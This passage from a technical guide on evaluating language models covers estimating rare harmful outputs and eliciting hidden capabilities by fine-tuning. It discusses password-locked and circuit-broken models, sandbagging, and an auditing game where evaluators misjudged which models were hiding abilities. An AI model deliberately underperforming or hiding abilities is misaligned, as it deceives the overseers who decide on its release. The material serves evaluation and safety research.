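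A third study from 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues), found Angell and colleagues' method less reliable. It tested the method on toxic stories from a model of 33 million parameters, with 14,336 samples per estimate and 40 repeats. For a prompt with a rate of about 1 in 80,000, the average estimate was 35% too high. By the standard error formula above, the estimates also varied more between repeats than they would have under plain sampling with the same number of samples. The rate of 1 in 80,000 was itself uncertain by about 28%, because it came from only 13 toxic stories in a million samples.

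Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the definition of harm. They tuned each method to stories above a high toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58%, because the altered model rarely wrote the milder stories that now counted as harmful. Evaluators should settle the judge's instructions before they tune an altered model, and draw new samples if they later broaden those instructions.

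### Sampling without an altered model

Liu and colleagues' own method samples every token from the real model. It pauses generation at set points, groups the partial replies by how likely they seem to become harmful, and carries a similar number from each group into the next round. To do this, it copies replies in small groups and drops some from large ones, then adjusts the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

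Suppose 100 partial replies start with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them look as if they might turn harmful. After regrouping, 50 continuations come from those two, with a weight of 0.0004 each, and 50 come from the other 98, with a weight of 0.0196 each. If five of the first 50 end up harmful and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Without regrouping, the evaluator would have seen only two continuations of the suspicious openings instead of 50. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

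The best versions group partial replies by the model's internal activations, which requires more than grey-box access. On the story prompt above, they were about twice as efficient as plain sampling. A version that used only the judge's score was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, because an unfinished reply often shows no sign of harm.

On Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples, the activation-based version had errors of 14% to 26% on three kinds of harmful request, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But plain sampling would be about as accurate on two of the three, because their true rates were between 2% and 4%, so 1,024 samples would contain 26 to 39 harmful replies. The activation-based version was clearly better than plain sampling on the third, which had a true rate of 0.25%.

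### What grey-box access permits

An evaluator with grey-box access can carry out every step of importance sampling, but the altered model would be cruder than the ones used in the published tests.

| Step | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|
| Get an altered model | Unfiltered fine-tuning, or a helpful-only version |
| Draw replies from it | Sampling at a known temperature, without cut-offs |
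| Calculate the weights | Log-probabilities from both models for text the evaluator supplies |
| Let the real model finish a reply (optional) | A way to supply the opening of a reply |

A fine-tuned copy can serve as the altered model. Angell and colleagues mention this option but didn't test it. Yang and colleagues trained copies, but with a custom loss, which counts as white-box access. An evaluator limited to ordinary fine-tuning has less control over how far the copy drifts from the original, so checking the effective sample size matters more.

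The developer is most likely to overlook the third step. Both models have to score exactly the same text, which the real model did not write and would hardly ever write. Log-probabilities for only the sampled or top few tokens are therefore not enough. Angell and colleagues left to future work a version for evaluators who have only logits and the ability to supply an opening.

The weights also have to match the sampling settings the evaluator wants to study. Log-probabilities at a temperature of 1 without cut-offs give the failure rate at those settings, which may differ from the rate in a product that runs with a top-p of 0.95. For a model that reasons first, the weight has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. The evaluator can't calculate the weight if the developer hides or summarises the reasoning. Even with visible reasoning, thousands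 of tokens of it would make the weight very unstable. Angell and colleagues give the formula for models that reason first but tested only models that answer directly.

If the evaluator can define the event by a single token, no altered model is necessary. Yang and colleagues calculated their reference values by sampling ordinary replies and adding up, at each position, the probability that the token $v$ would come next, stopping once it had appeared:

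$$\mu_v = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\sum_{t} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}\{v \notin y_{<t}\}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Every reply contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears in it. For the rarest 50-token events on GPT-2, the standard error was below 1% of the estimate. Defining the event by a token is a weakness, because a refusal may contain the same word as a harmful answer.

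A good estimate for one request may also be far off for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing the meaning, and some estimates moved by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. They confirmed the pattern with plain sampling on 100 requests. With 100 replies per wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the riskiest rewordings. To describe the risk from a kind of request, an evaluator therefore has to estimate the rate for many wordings of it.

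### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

Even several hundred wordings are few compared with the number of prompts a product receives. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) showed how to use the worst prompts in a small test to predict how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to produce a harmful behaviour. They measure each test prompt's probability $p_i$ of producing the behaviour, convert it to a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$, and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts that under fairly general conditions these points lie close to a straight line, which the evaluator can extend.

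For example, suppose that among 1,000 prompts the highest probability is 0.001 and the tenth highest is 0.00001. The tenth highest stands for the worst prompt in about 100. If the points lie on a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by 0.6:

| Number of prompts | $-\log p$ of the worst prompt | Probability of a harmful reply to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 11.5 | 0.001% |
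| 1,000 (observed) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8.3% |

No prompt in the test had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful reply, but among 100,000 prompts, one is forecast to have a chance of about 1 in 12.

Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts rather than the top ten. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If that average covers the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten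 must have been very far off.

For most of these tests, $p_i$ was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. An evaluator can read this probability from log-probabilities in a single query, but it leaves out every other wording. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 replies to each prompt and checking them for a keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, and were right three times out of four about whether the worst prompt would have more than a 50% chance of success. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating $p_i$ with importance sampling, which would cover all wordings with less compute than repeated sampling.

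They also tried a simpler prediction with their reworded requests, putting 30% in a test set and the rest in a simulated deployment. The test set predicted the chance of meeting a prompt above a given level of risk. Because the split was random, most requests probably had rewordings in both sets, which made the task easier than predicting the risk from new requests.

The forecast depends on the test prompts resembling those in deployment. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same source and never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Attackers, however, adapt their prompts to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines how the forecast goes wrong. Random variation in the top ten scores tends to make it too high. A tail that bends away from the line can make it too high or too low, and a rare kind of prompt missing from the test makes it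 too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast of how likely a model was to open with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In their two main settings, a game in which the model must keep a password secret and a simulated maze with traps, fine-tuning cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 60 and 14. Only a developer could do this to a product, since an outside evaluator has to assess the model as it is. Evaluators can instead widen the range of prompts in the test and treat the forecast as a possible underestimate.

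### Searching for rare prompts

Forecasting does not identify the dangerous prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) began work on estimating how common such prompts are. They ran models with one, two or four layers at a temperature of 0, so that each prompt had one fixed output, and asked how likely a random prompt was to produce a particular token. They used about 4.3 billion runs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

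Importance sampling works here too, but the evaluator draws prompts rather than replies from an altered distribution, and weights each prompt by the ratio of its probability under the original distribution to its probability under the altered one. This did better than extrapolating from a curve fitted to the model's logits. However, it only works if the evaluator finds at least one prompt that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton illustrate the problem with a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to work out by treating the function's output as random.

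Wu and Hilton's methods use gradients or activations, so they need white-box access. They also require the probability of every prompt, which the evaluator doesn't know for real users' messages. For future work, Wu and Hilton suggest having a second model write the prompts, since its log-probabilities would provide those probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest outputs the search often fails and the estimate comes out as zero. Their method, which looks for dangerous activations rather than dangerous prompts, beat the best earlier activation-based method on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The earlier method could do better when underestimates counted for much more, because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to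 release a model usually has more to lose from an underestimate, so an evaluator whose search finds nothing should report an upper bound rather than a rate of zero.

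## Fine-tuning a model to show what it can do

When a model fails a test, fine-tuning a copy on similar tasks can often show whether the model lacks the ability or isn't using it, because a model that already has an ability tends to need very little training to show it. Sampling and log-probabilities can't distinguish the two cases because they describe the model as it stands.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes prompting a helpful-only model and fine-tuning for the particular dangerous task as two common ways to elicit abilities. One helpful-only model is enough for many tests, but fine-tuning takes new data and a new training run for each ability. It therefore makes sense to save fine-tuning for abilities where a low score would count in favour of releasing the model.

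### The procedure

1. Choose tasks that represent the ability in the claim and that someone can grade reliably.
2. Divide the questions before any training. With 500 questions, 150 could go to training, 100 to validation (choosing between settings) and 250 to the test. Variants of the same question belong in the same group, or the model will have seen part of the test.
3. Find the best prompted score. Try several prompts on the validation questions, including some that contain worked answers from the training group, then run the best one on the test.
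4. Obtain demonstrations for the training questions, or a way to grade the model's own answers.
5. Train several copies, with different random seeds and different selections of demonstrations, and save each copy at several points during training.
6. Choose the saved version with the highest validation score and run it once on the test.
7. Subtract the best prompted score from the fine-tuned score to get the score gain. The higher of the two scores is the estimate of the model's ability, and the true ability may be higher still.

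Step 6 follows the same rule as choosing sampling settings on practice tasks. Suppose an evaluator saves three equally able versions of the model and reports the best score on the 250 test questions. If each version's true score is 50%, each measured score has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the three scores would be 2.7 points too high on average. The real bias is smaller because versions from the same run tend to get the same questions right.

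### Password-locked models

An evaluator can't check whether fine-tuning has brought out all of a real model's ability, because nobody knows what its true ability is. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training models to give strong answers if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. Each model's score with the password showed its true ability. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of that ability came back.

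The password was an innocuous sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which appeared at the start and end of the prompt. Most of the weak training examples contained a wrong password, so the model learned to respond only to the right one.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Demonstrations | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder, 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's answers | Close to the true ability |
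| Mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math, 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's answers | Close to the true ability |
| Explaining a bug in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder, 7B | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations | Well below it |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct letters | Close to the true ability |

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were barely better than four. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, it took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers require fewer demonstrations because they contain more information and are harder to memorise. A choice among four options carries at most two bits, while a full solution shows the model what kind of work the evaluator wants.

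When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a single demonstration, they trained on it at least 256 times. For any set of fewer than 256 demonstrations, they tried three lengths of training, with 256, 512 or 1,024 examples in total, counting repeats. An evaluator who stopped after three or four passes might have found no gain and wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability. Reports should state both the number of demonstrations and the number of passes.

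They chose between the three lengths by looking at test scores, which the procedure above rules out. This probably made little difference, because their smallest test set had about 745 problems, so the bias would be at most about 1.5 points by the calculation above. Averaging over three random seeds would also reduce the part of the bias that comes from chance in training.

The recovered ability also extended beyond the topics in the demonstrations. After training on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, models did about as well in the other areas as models trained on demonstrations from all of them. In a model locked on both code and mathematics, training on one unlocked the other. This usually worked even when each topic had its own password, although results on MMLU varied by subject. An evaluator who doesn't want to write demonstrations of dangerous work may therefore be able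 to train on a harmless topic and test on the dangerous one.

Poor demonstrations are a more serious limitation. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their true ability, however many demonstrations they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. If Claude 3 was much better, training it to copy the earlier model's answers could have hidden the difference.

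Correct demonstrations can also be unsuitable for fine-tuning. On the bug-explaining task, fine-tuning on the reference explanations left a large performance gap, while fine-tuning on explanations from the strong model behind the lock closed it. The locked model probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. Outside an experiment, evaluators can't get the strong model's best answers, so it's worth trying demonstrations from more than one source.

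These locks were probably easier to break than real sandbagging would be. The strong behaviour had been trained in recently and depended on one simple trigger, and nobody had tried to make the locks resist fine-tuning. On two of the four tasks, even training on the weak model's answers raised the score slightly. In a separate experiment, tiny models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. The single-demonstration result is evidence that fine-tuning can work with very little data, but it doesn't show that one demonstration is enough to rule out an ability.

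### Demonstrations or a grader

Supervised fine-tuning is the natural first choice if good demonstrations exist. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, each run took about one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with three for reinforcement learning. But if the model is better at the task than the people writing the demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning may only bring it up to their level.

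Reinforcement learning can go further because the model learns from its own best answers. Greenblatt and colleagues used a simple version called expert iteration. In each round, the model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems, and they fine-tuned it on the 64 best. They ran 50 rounds, which meant grading 32,000 answers. Automatic tests can grade that many answers when the task is writing code, but a biologist who spent five minutes on each answer would need about 2,700 hours.

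How well this works depends on how often the model succeeds at the start. If 5% of its answers are correct, the 640 answers in the first round include about 32 correct ones, which make up half of the 64 used for training. If 1% are correct, about six of the 64 are correct. At 0.1%, there is a 53% chance that all 640 answers are wrong, and in that case the model trains on 64 wrong answers chosen at random.

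Expert iteration and a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers recovered most of the hidden ability on code and bug explanations. They did worse on mathematics, because the weak model that the locked model imitated hardly ever solved a problem. Real sandbagging could be harder still to overcome, because the model may never give a correct answer.

The grader can also cause problems. When Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail code tests with ratings from GPT-3.5, the model learned faster at first, but its code eventually got worse because the highest-rated answers were not always correct. An evaluator who uses a model as the grader should check progress on the validation questions with a more reliable measure.

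Training on demonstrations before reinforcement learning often worked better than reinforcement learning alone. After a few demonstrations of middling quality, the model succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it beyond the level of the demonstrations. This is probably the most useful approach for dangerous tasks, where good demonstrations are scarce but experts can recognise a good answer.

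### The Elicitation Game and later tests

Hofstätter and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a harder kind called circuit-broken models. Extra training scrambles a circuit-broken model's activations when the password is missing, so the lock affects the internal computation as well as the answers. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that, in that study, prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for code. Steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the activations, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

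A later test on the models they released gave a less clear result. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, measured accuracy on two versions of Mistral, one a base model and the other trained to follow instructions:

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
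|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Supplying the opening of the reply | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Putting five examples in the prompt beat both ordinary kinds of fine-tuning by a wide margin on the password-locked models, but fine-tuning beat the five examples on the circuit-broken ones. The last row shows Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which compares the model's activations when it performs well and when it performs badly, then trains only the parts whose connections weaken most. It was the most consistent method, but it requires access to the model's internals.

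A likely reason fine-tuning did poorly is that it used too little data. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main experiments. If they did the same here, the result fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that multiple-choice questions need hundreds of demonstrations. The result also shows why the procedure compares the fine-tuned model's score with the best prompted score. An evaluator who only fine-tuned the locked instruct model would have estimated its accuracy at about 20%, when a better prompt could get more than 50%.

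Small numbers of demonstrations also make the result depend heavily on luck. Niyigaba and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to underperform, then fine-tuned all its weights five times with each number of demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Average MMLU score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63.6% | 19.3 points |
| 8 | 66.0% | 13.1 points |
| 16 | 73.8% | 2.0 points |

With four demonstrations, a single run could easily have missed most of the ability. Using 16 demonstrations raised the average score by 10 points, but the bigger change was that scores became similar across runs. If scores vary between runs as widely as they did with four demonstrations, the evaluator should add more demonstrations before drawing any conclusion from a low score.

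### Editing activations instead of weights

In August 2026, Le and colleagues showed that a different kind of steering can match fine-tuning. Hofstätter and colleagues' version pushed the activations in a chosen direction by a fixed amount. Le and colleagues' method, reference-grafting, sets them to the value they have when the model is performing honestly. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and $v$ is the direction that best separates honest from sandbagged performance, the edit is

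$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^{*}v$$

The middle term removes whatever value the activations currently have along $v$, and the last term puts in the honest value $t^{*}$.

The exact value matters because the locks released abruptly at a threshold. In one small Qwen model, the value was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero recovered only about a third of the hidden ability on average, and stopping short of the threshold would have made steering look ineffective.

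Le and colleagues report their results as the share of the gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score after elicitation} - \text{locked score}}{\text{score with password} - \text{locked score}}$$

If a model scores 10% when locked, 90% with the password and 86% after elicitation, the method has recovered 95% of the gap. On multiple-choice questions, across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered between 94% and 101%, and fine-tuning between 90% and 103%. Adding random noise to the weights, another proposed method, recovered at most 3%. Grafting recovered 92% to 105% on three models specialised in code, but only 39% on a general model, which also wrote worse code afterwards.

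Grafting needs examples of the model performing honestly, and in most of these tests the researchers got them by using the password, which a real evaluator would not have. When Le and colleagues worked without it, they recovered only about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. Two to five honest examples were enough, and they could come from a harmless subject such as school science. But they had to come from a model with the same kind of sandbagging. A direction learned from a model told to underperform recovered almost nothing in a model trained to underperform.

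The method failed on circuit-broken models. On Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken models, grafting made the score slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. On the model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, grafting seemed to recover 89% when the researchers looked only at the probability of each answer letter. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and grafting recovered 35% of the gap in coherent answers. Evaluators who elicit an ability with a multiple-choice test should confirm that the model can use it in a full answer.

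The methods differ in what the developer has to allow:

| Method | Access | What the evaluator supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Prompts | A few correct answers |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Unfiltered training on uploaded data | Correct answers, from a handful to several hundred |
| Expert iteration | The same, plus many samples and permission to keep training the same copy | A grader |
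| Other reinforcement learning | A training service that accepts grades or pairs of answers | A grader |
| Reference-grafting | Reading and changing activations | A few examples of honest performance |

On Charnock and colleagues' scale, prompting needs AL1, fine-tuning needs AL2 and grafting needs AL3. Expert iteration is useful at AL2 because it alternates between ordinary sampling and supervised fine-tuning, so the developer doesn't have to build a separate reinforcement learning service.

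*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that anyone with the weight access needed to edit activations can already use supervised fine-tuning. The main reason to also edit activations by grafting is that it changes no weights and gives the model no information about individual questions, so if the score rises, the model must already have had the ability. A score gain from fine-tuning doesn't prove that by itself.

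### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Training on correct answers can bring out skills a model already has, and it can also teach the model something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that knowing whether the training was supervised or used reinforcement learning isn't enough to tell which happened. Supervised training may use demonstrations from a stronger model that contain knowledge the trained model lacked, while reinforcement learning may only make a rare correct answer more common.

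How quickly the score rises is better evidence. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information the model takes from its training data:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on demonstration $i$ just before it trains on it for the first time, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new questions. Measured in bits, the losses might look like this for two models learning the same task from eight demonstrations:

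| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | New questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the ability | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lacks the ability | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Both models end up equally good. The first model takes in 7 bits, all from the first demonstration, so its average falls from 1.75 bits per demonstration after four demonstrations to 0.9 after eight. The second has taken in only 1 bit per demonstration after four, and its loss on new questions is still 7. After all eight, it has taken in 41 bits, or about 5 per demonstration. A falling average suggests that training is revealing an ability the model already had, while a rising average suggests that the model is learning the ability from the demonstrations.

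An evaluator with grey-box access can calculate this if the training service reports the loss on each demonstration during the first pass, or gives log-probabilities for supplied text at each stage. *Bits That Count* uses the same measure and reports that revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. To test cause and effect, Donoway and colleagues also taught a model a skill such as multiplication before training it on a later task. This reduced the information it needed for the later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and its learning then resembled the pattern in the first row of the table.

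The measure covers only supervised training, and it depends on the training settings, so an evaluator has to keep those fixed when comparing models. Learning the format of an answer can also look like revealing an ability, because it produces a large improvement very early. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the text that contains the answer.

Slow learning is weaker evidence than fast learning about whether a model already had a skill. Greenblatt and colleagues' MMLU model certainly had the hidden ability, yet it needed hundreds of demonstrations to show it. A large gain from four demonstrations is therefore a good sign that the model already had the skill, but a model that needs 400 may have had it already or learned it from the demonstrations.

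The number of weights that have to change is another clue. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands could recover 95%. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a similar restriction to look for hidden behaviours. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of a small set of added weights, the false claims reached 64% of their level under full training, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

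This experiment tested tendencies, not skills, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. But evaluators can use similar controls without restricting any weights. They can give the same demonstrations to an older or smaller model that almost certainly lacks the ability. If its score rises just as much, the demonstrations are probably teaching the task. They can also test on topics that the demonstrations don't cover, where any facts the model uses must have come from elsewhere.

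### Who will be able to fine-tune the model

Whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it matters most when users can only send prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt can bring it out without supplying the ability itself. A user might find such a prompt for a hidden ability, and a sandbagging model might use the ability when nobody is testing it. An ability that exists only in the evaluator's fine-tuned copy poses neither risk, and counting it would make the product look more dangerous than it is.

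If the weights are public or the developer sells fine-tuning, users can repeat the evaluator's training. The relevant result is then the score they could reach with the data, money and expertise they are likely to have. Whether the ability was hidden or absent mainly affects how much data and time they need. Bringing out a hidden ability might take one demonstration and an afternoon, while teaching a missing one might take thousands of expert answers. Someone who already has that many expert answers about a dangerous task may also need the model less. The evaluator should therefore report scores at several training set sizes, such as 1, 16, 256 and 4,000 demonstrations, and say who could realistically obtain each.

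The same applies if the threat is theft of the weights. A well-funded thief could afford the largest of those training sets, so the evaluator should use the highest score, even if part of it reflects ability the model learned during fine-tuning.

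## When a score gain misleads

Evaluators can be misled when they treat a jump in score after fine-tuning as proof that a model was sandbagging, or the lack of a jump as proof that it wasn't. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested both inferences on models whose hidden abilities they knew. The people acting as evaluators misjudged three of the five models, even after they were allowed to train them.

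### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team chose the tests and prepared five models. Cedar and Oak were sandbagging, and Baobab, Maple and Yew were honest. The blue team had to find out which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made the models.

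The sandbagging models were password-locked, like those in the 2024 experiments, so the red team could measure their hidden capabilities. The password had to raise at least one test score by 10 percentage points or more. Non-sandbagging models could have odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, but could not score more than five points below the models they came from.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes for deception on the models' activations, but it could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model. Nobody told the team between the phases how it had done.

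To win, the blue team had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest one at most 50%. For every accusation, it also needed evidence that the referee found reasonably clear.

| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, phase one | Probability of sandbagging, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
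| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it reported that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The team's true beliefs were probably less extreme than the probabilities it reported, because the rules rewarded probabilities of 90% or more.

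Even the correct verdict on Oak in the first phase was partly luck. The team most strongly suspected sandbagging on a reasoning test, where Oak was not sandbagging, and gave a lower probability, 75%, that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking test, where it was.

The blue team had done better in an earlier practice game. In 40 person-hours, it put the probability of sandbagging at 91% for one sandbagging model and 49% for the other, and at no more than 30% for any of the three honest models. But those honest models were unmodified and had no odd behaviors, so the practice game was a much easier test of whether the team would make false accusations.

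### What a single demonstration revealed

For each test it had time to cover, the blue team looked for a question that the stronger model reliably got right and the suspect reliably got wrong. It then trained the suspect on the correct answer to that one question for up to 64 passes. It used only one demonstration because it expected this to unlock a sandbagging model's hidden abilities while teaching an honest model little.

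The next table shows the gains in percentage points, including some that Taylor and colleagues measured only after the game. Bold marks tests on which the model was sandbagging by at least five points. The last two rows show unmodified Llama models. The blue team had the smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, as a trusted comparison. Cedar and Oak came from the larger one, Llama-3.3-70B.

| Model | Reasoning | Coding | Hacking | Science |
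|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | **17** | 9 | **28** | **17** |
| Oak | 7 | 6 | **36** | 5 |
| Baobab | 0 | 2 | Not included | 10 |
| Maple | 0 | 0 | Not included | 5 |
| Yew | 6 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Cedar's large gains on several tests raised the team's suspicion of it from 25% to 96%. Nothing in Cedar's transcripts had looked suspicious, and new prompts had helped it less than they helped some honest models. The deception probes had pointed to Cedar in the first phase, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

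The team missed Oak because it ran out of time to set up training on tool use, and Oak was sandbagging only on the hacking test, which requires software tools. Taylor and colleagues later found that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score from 28% to 64%. They believe this would have persuaded the team. But they ran this analysis knowing that Oak was sandbagging, so it is weaker evidence than a result from the game itself.

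An evaluator who treated Oak's whole gain from fine-tuning as deliberate concealment would also have overestimated its sandbagging almost threefold. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, to 41%. The Llama model it came from scored 56% on the same test, so the next 15 points of the gain only brought Oak back to that level. Either the red team's training had damaged Oak's ability or the password didn't unlock all of it. The last eight points are close to the six that the unmodified Llama model gained from the same kind of fine-tuning.

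### Why training on other tasks did not help

The team trained Oak on reasoning and coding demonstrations, and its hacking score stayed the same. Partly for this reason, the team cut its overall probability for Oak from 93% to 49%. This was a mistake, because Oak was already trying on the reasoning and coding tests, so training it on good answers to those questions created no pressure to change its behavior on hacking.

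Training on other tasks did work on Cedar, which was sandbagging on most tests. Training on a single science demonstration raised its hacking score by 17 points. In their summary of the *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* results, Taylor and Bloom explain that training on a task where a model was sandbagging often removed the sandbagging on other tasks, but training on a task where it wasn't sandbagging generally did not.

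This limits the shortcut of training on a harmless topic and testing on a dangerous one, which the 2024 experiments seemed to offer. The shortcut works only if the model also sandbags on the harmless topic. An evaluator can't assume that, since a model sandbagging to avoid restrictions would have the most reason to underperform on dangerous tasks.

A gain on a task the model wasn't trained on doesn't prove sandbagging. When the blue team trained the trusted Llama model on one coding demonstration, its reasoning score rose by 10 points, as much as after training on a reasoning demonstration.

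The blue team also trained the models on about 4,000 examples of answering requests they would normally refuse. Refusals fell almost to zero, but test scores mostly fell too. The sandbagging models in the game were answering badly rather than refusing, and training against refusals didn't change that. In earlier studies, this kind of training did unlock hidden abilities, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used examples much closer to the test questions. A helpful-only version can have the same weakness, since training a model not to refuse doesn't ensure that it tries to answer well.

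### Why honest models gain too

Two models that were not hiding any ability each gained 10 points from one demonstration. Baobab's gain was on the science test, and the team continued to accuse it. The trusted Llama model's gain was on the reasoning test, and it made the team less confident in the method as a whole.

Honest models often score below their best on a test's default prompt. They may format an answer badly, use a tool incorrectly or reason too briefly, and a demonstration can correct all of these. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team would probably have done better if the honest models had been performing at their best before the game. They add that real audits have the same problem.

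A model can also score highly on some tests by copying the demonstration. One of the red team's tests was tic-tac-toe against a program that always made the same replies, so a model could succeed by repeating the demonstrated moves. Baobab's score rose from 28% to 98%, and Maple's from 5% to 59%. An evaluator can avoid this by checking whether the demonstration contains anything that would solve other questions in the test.

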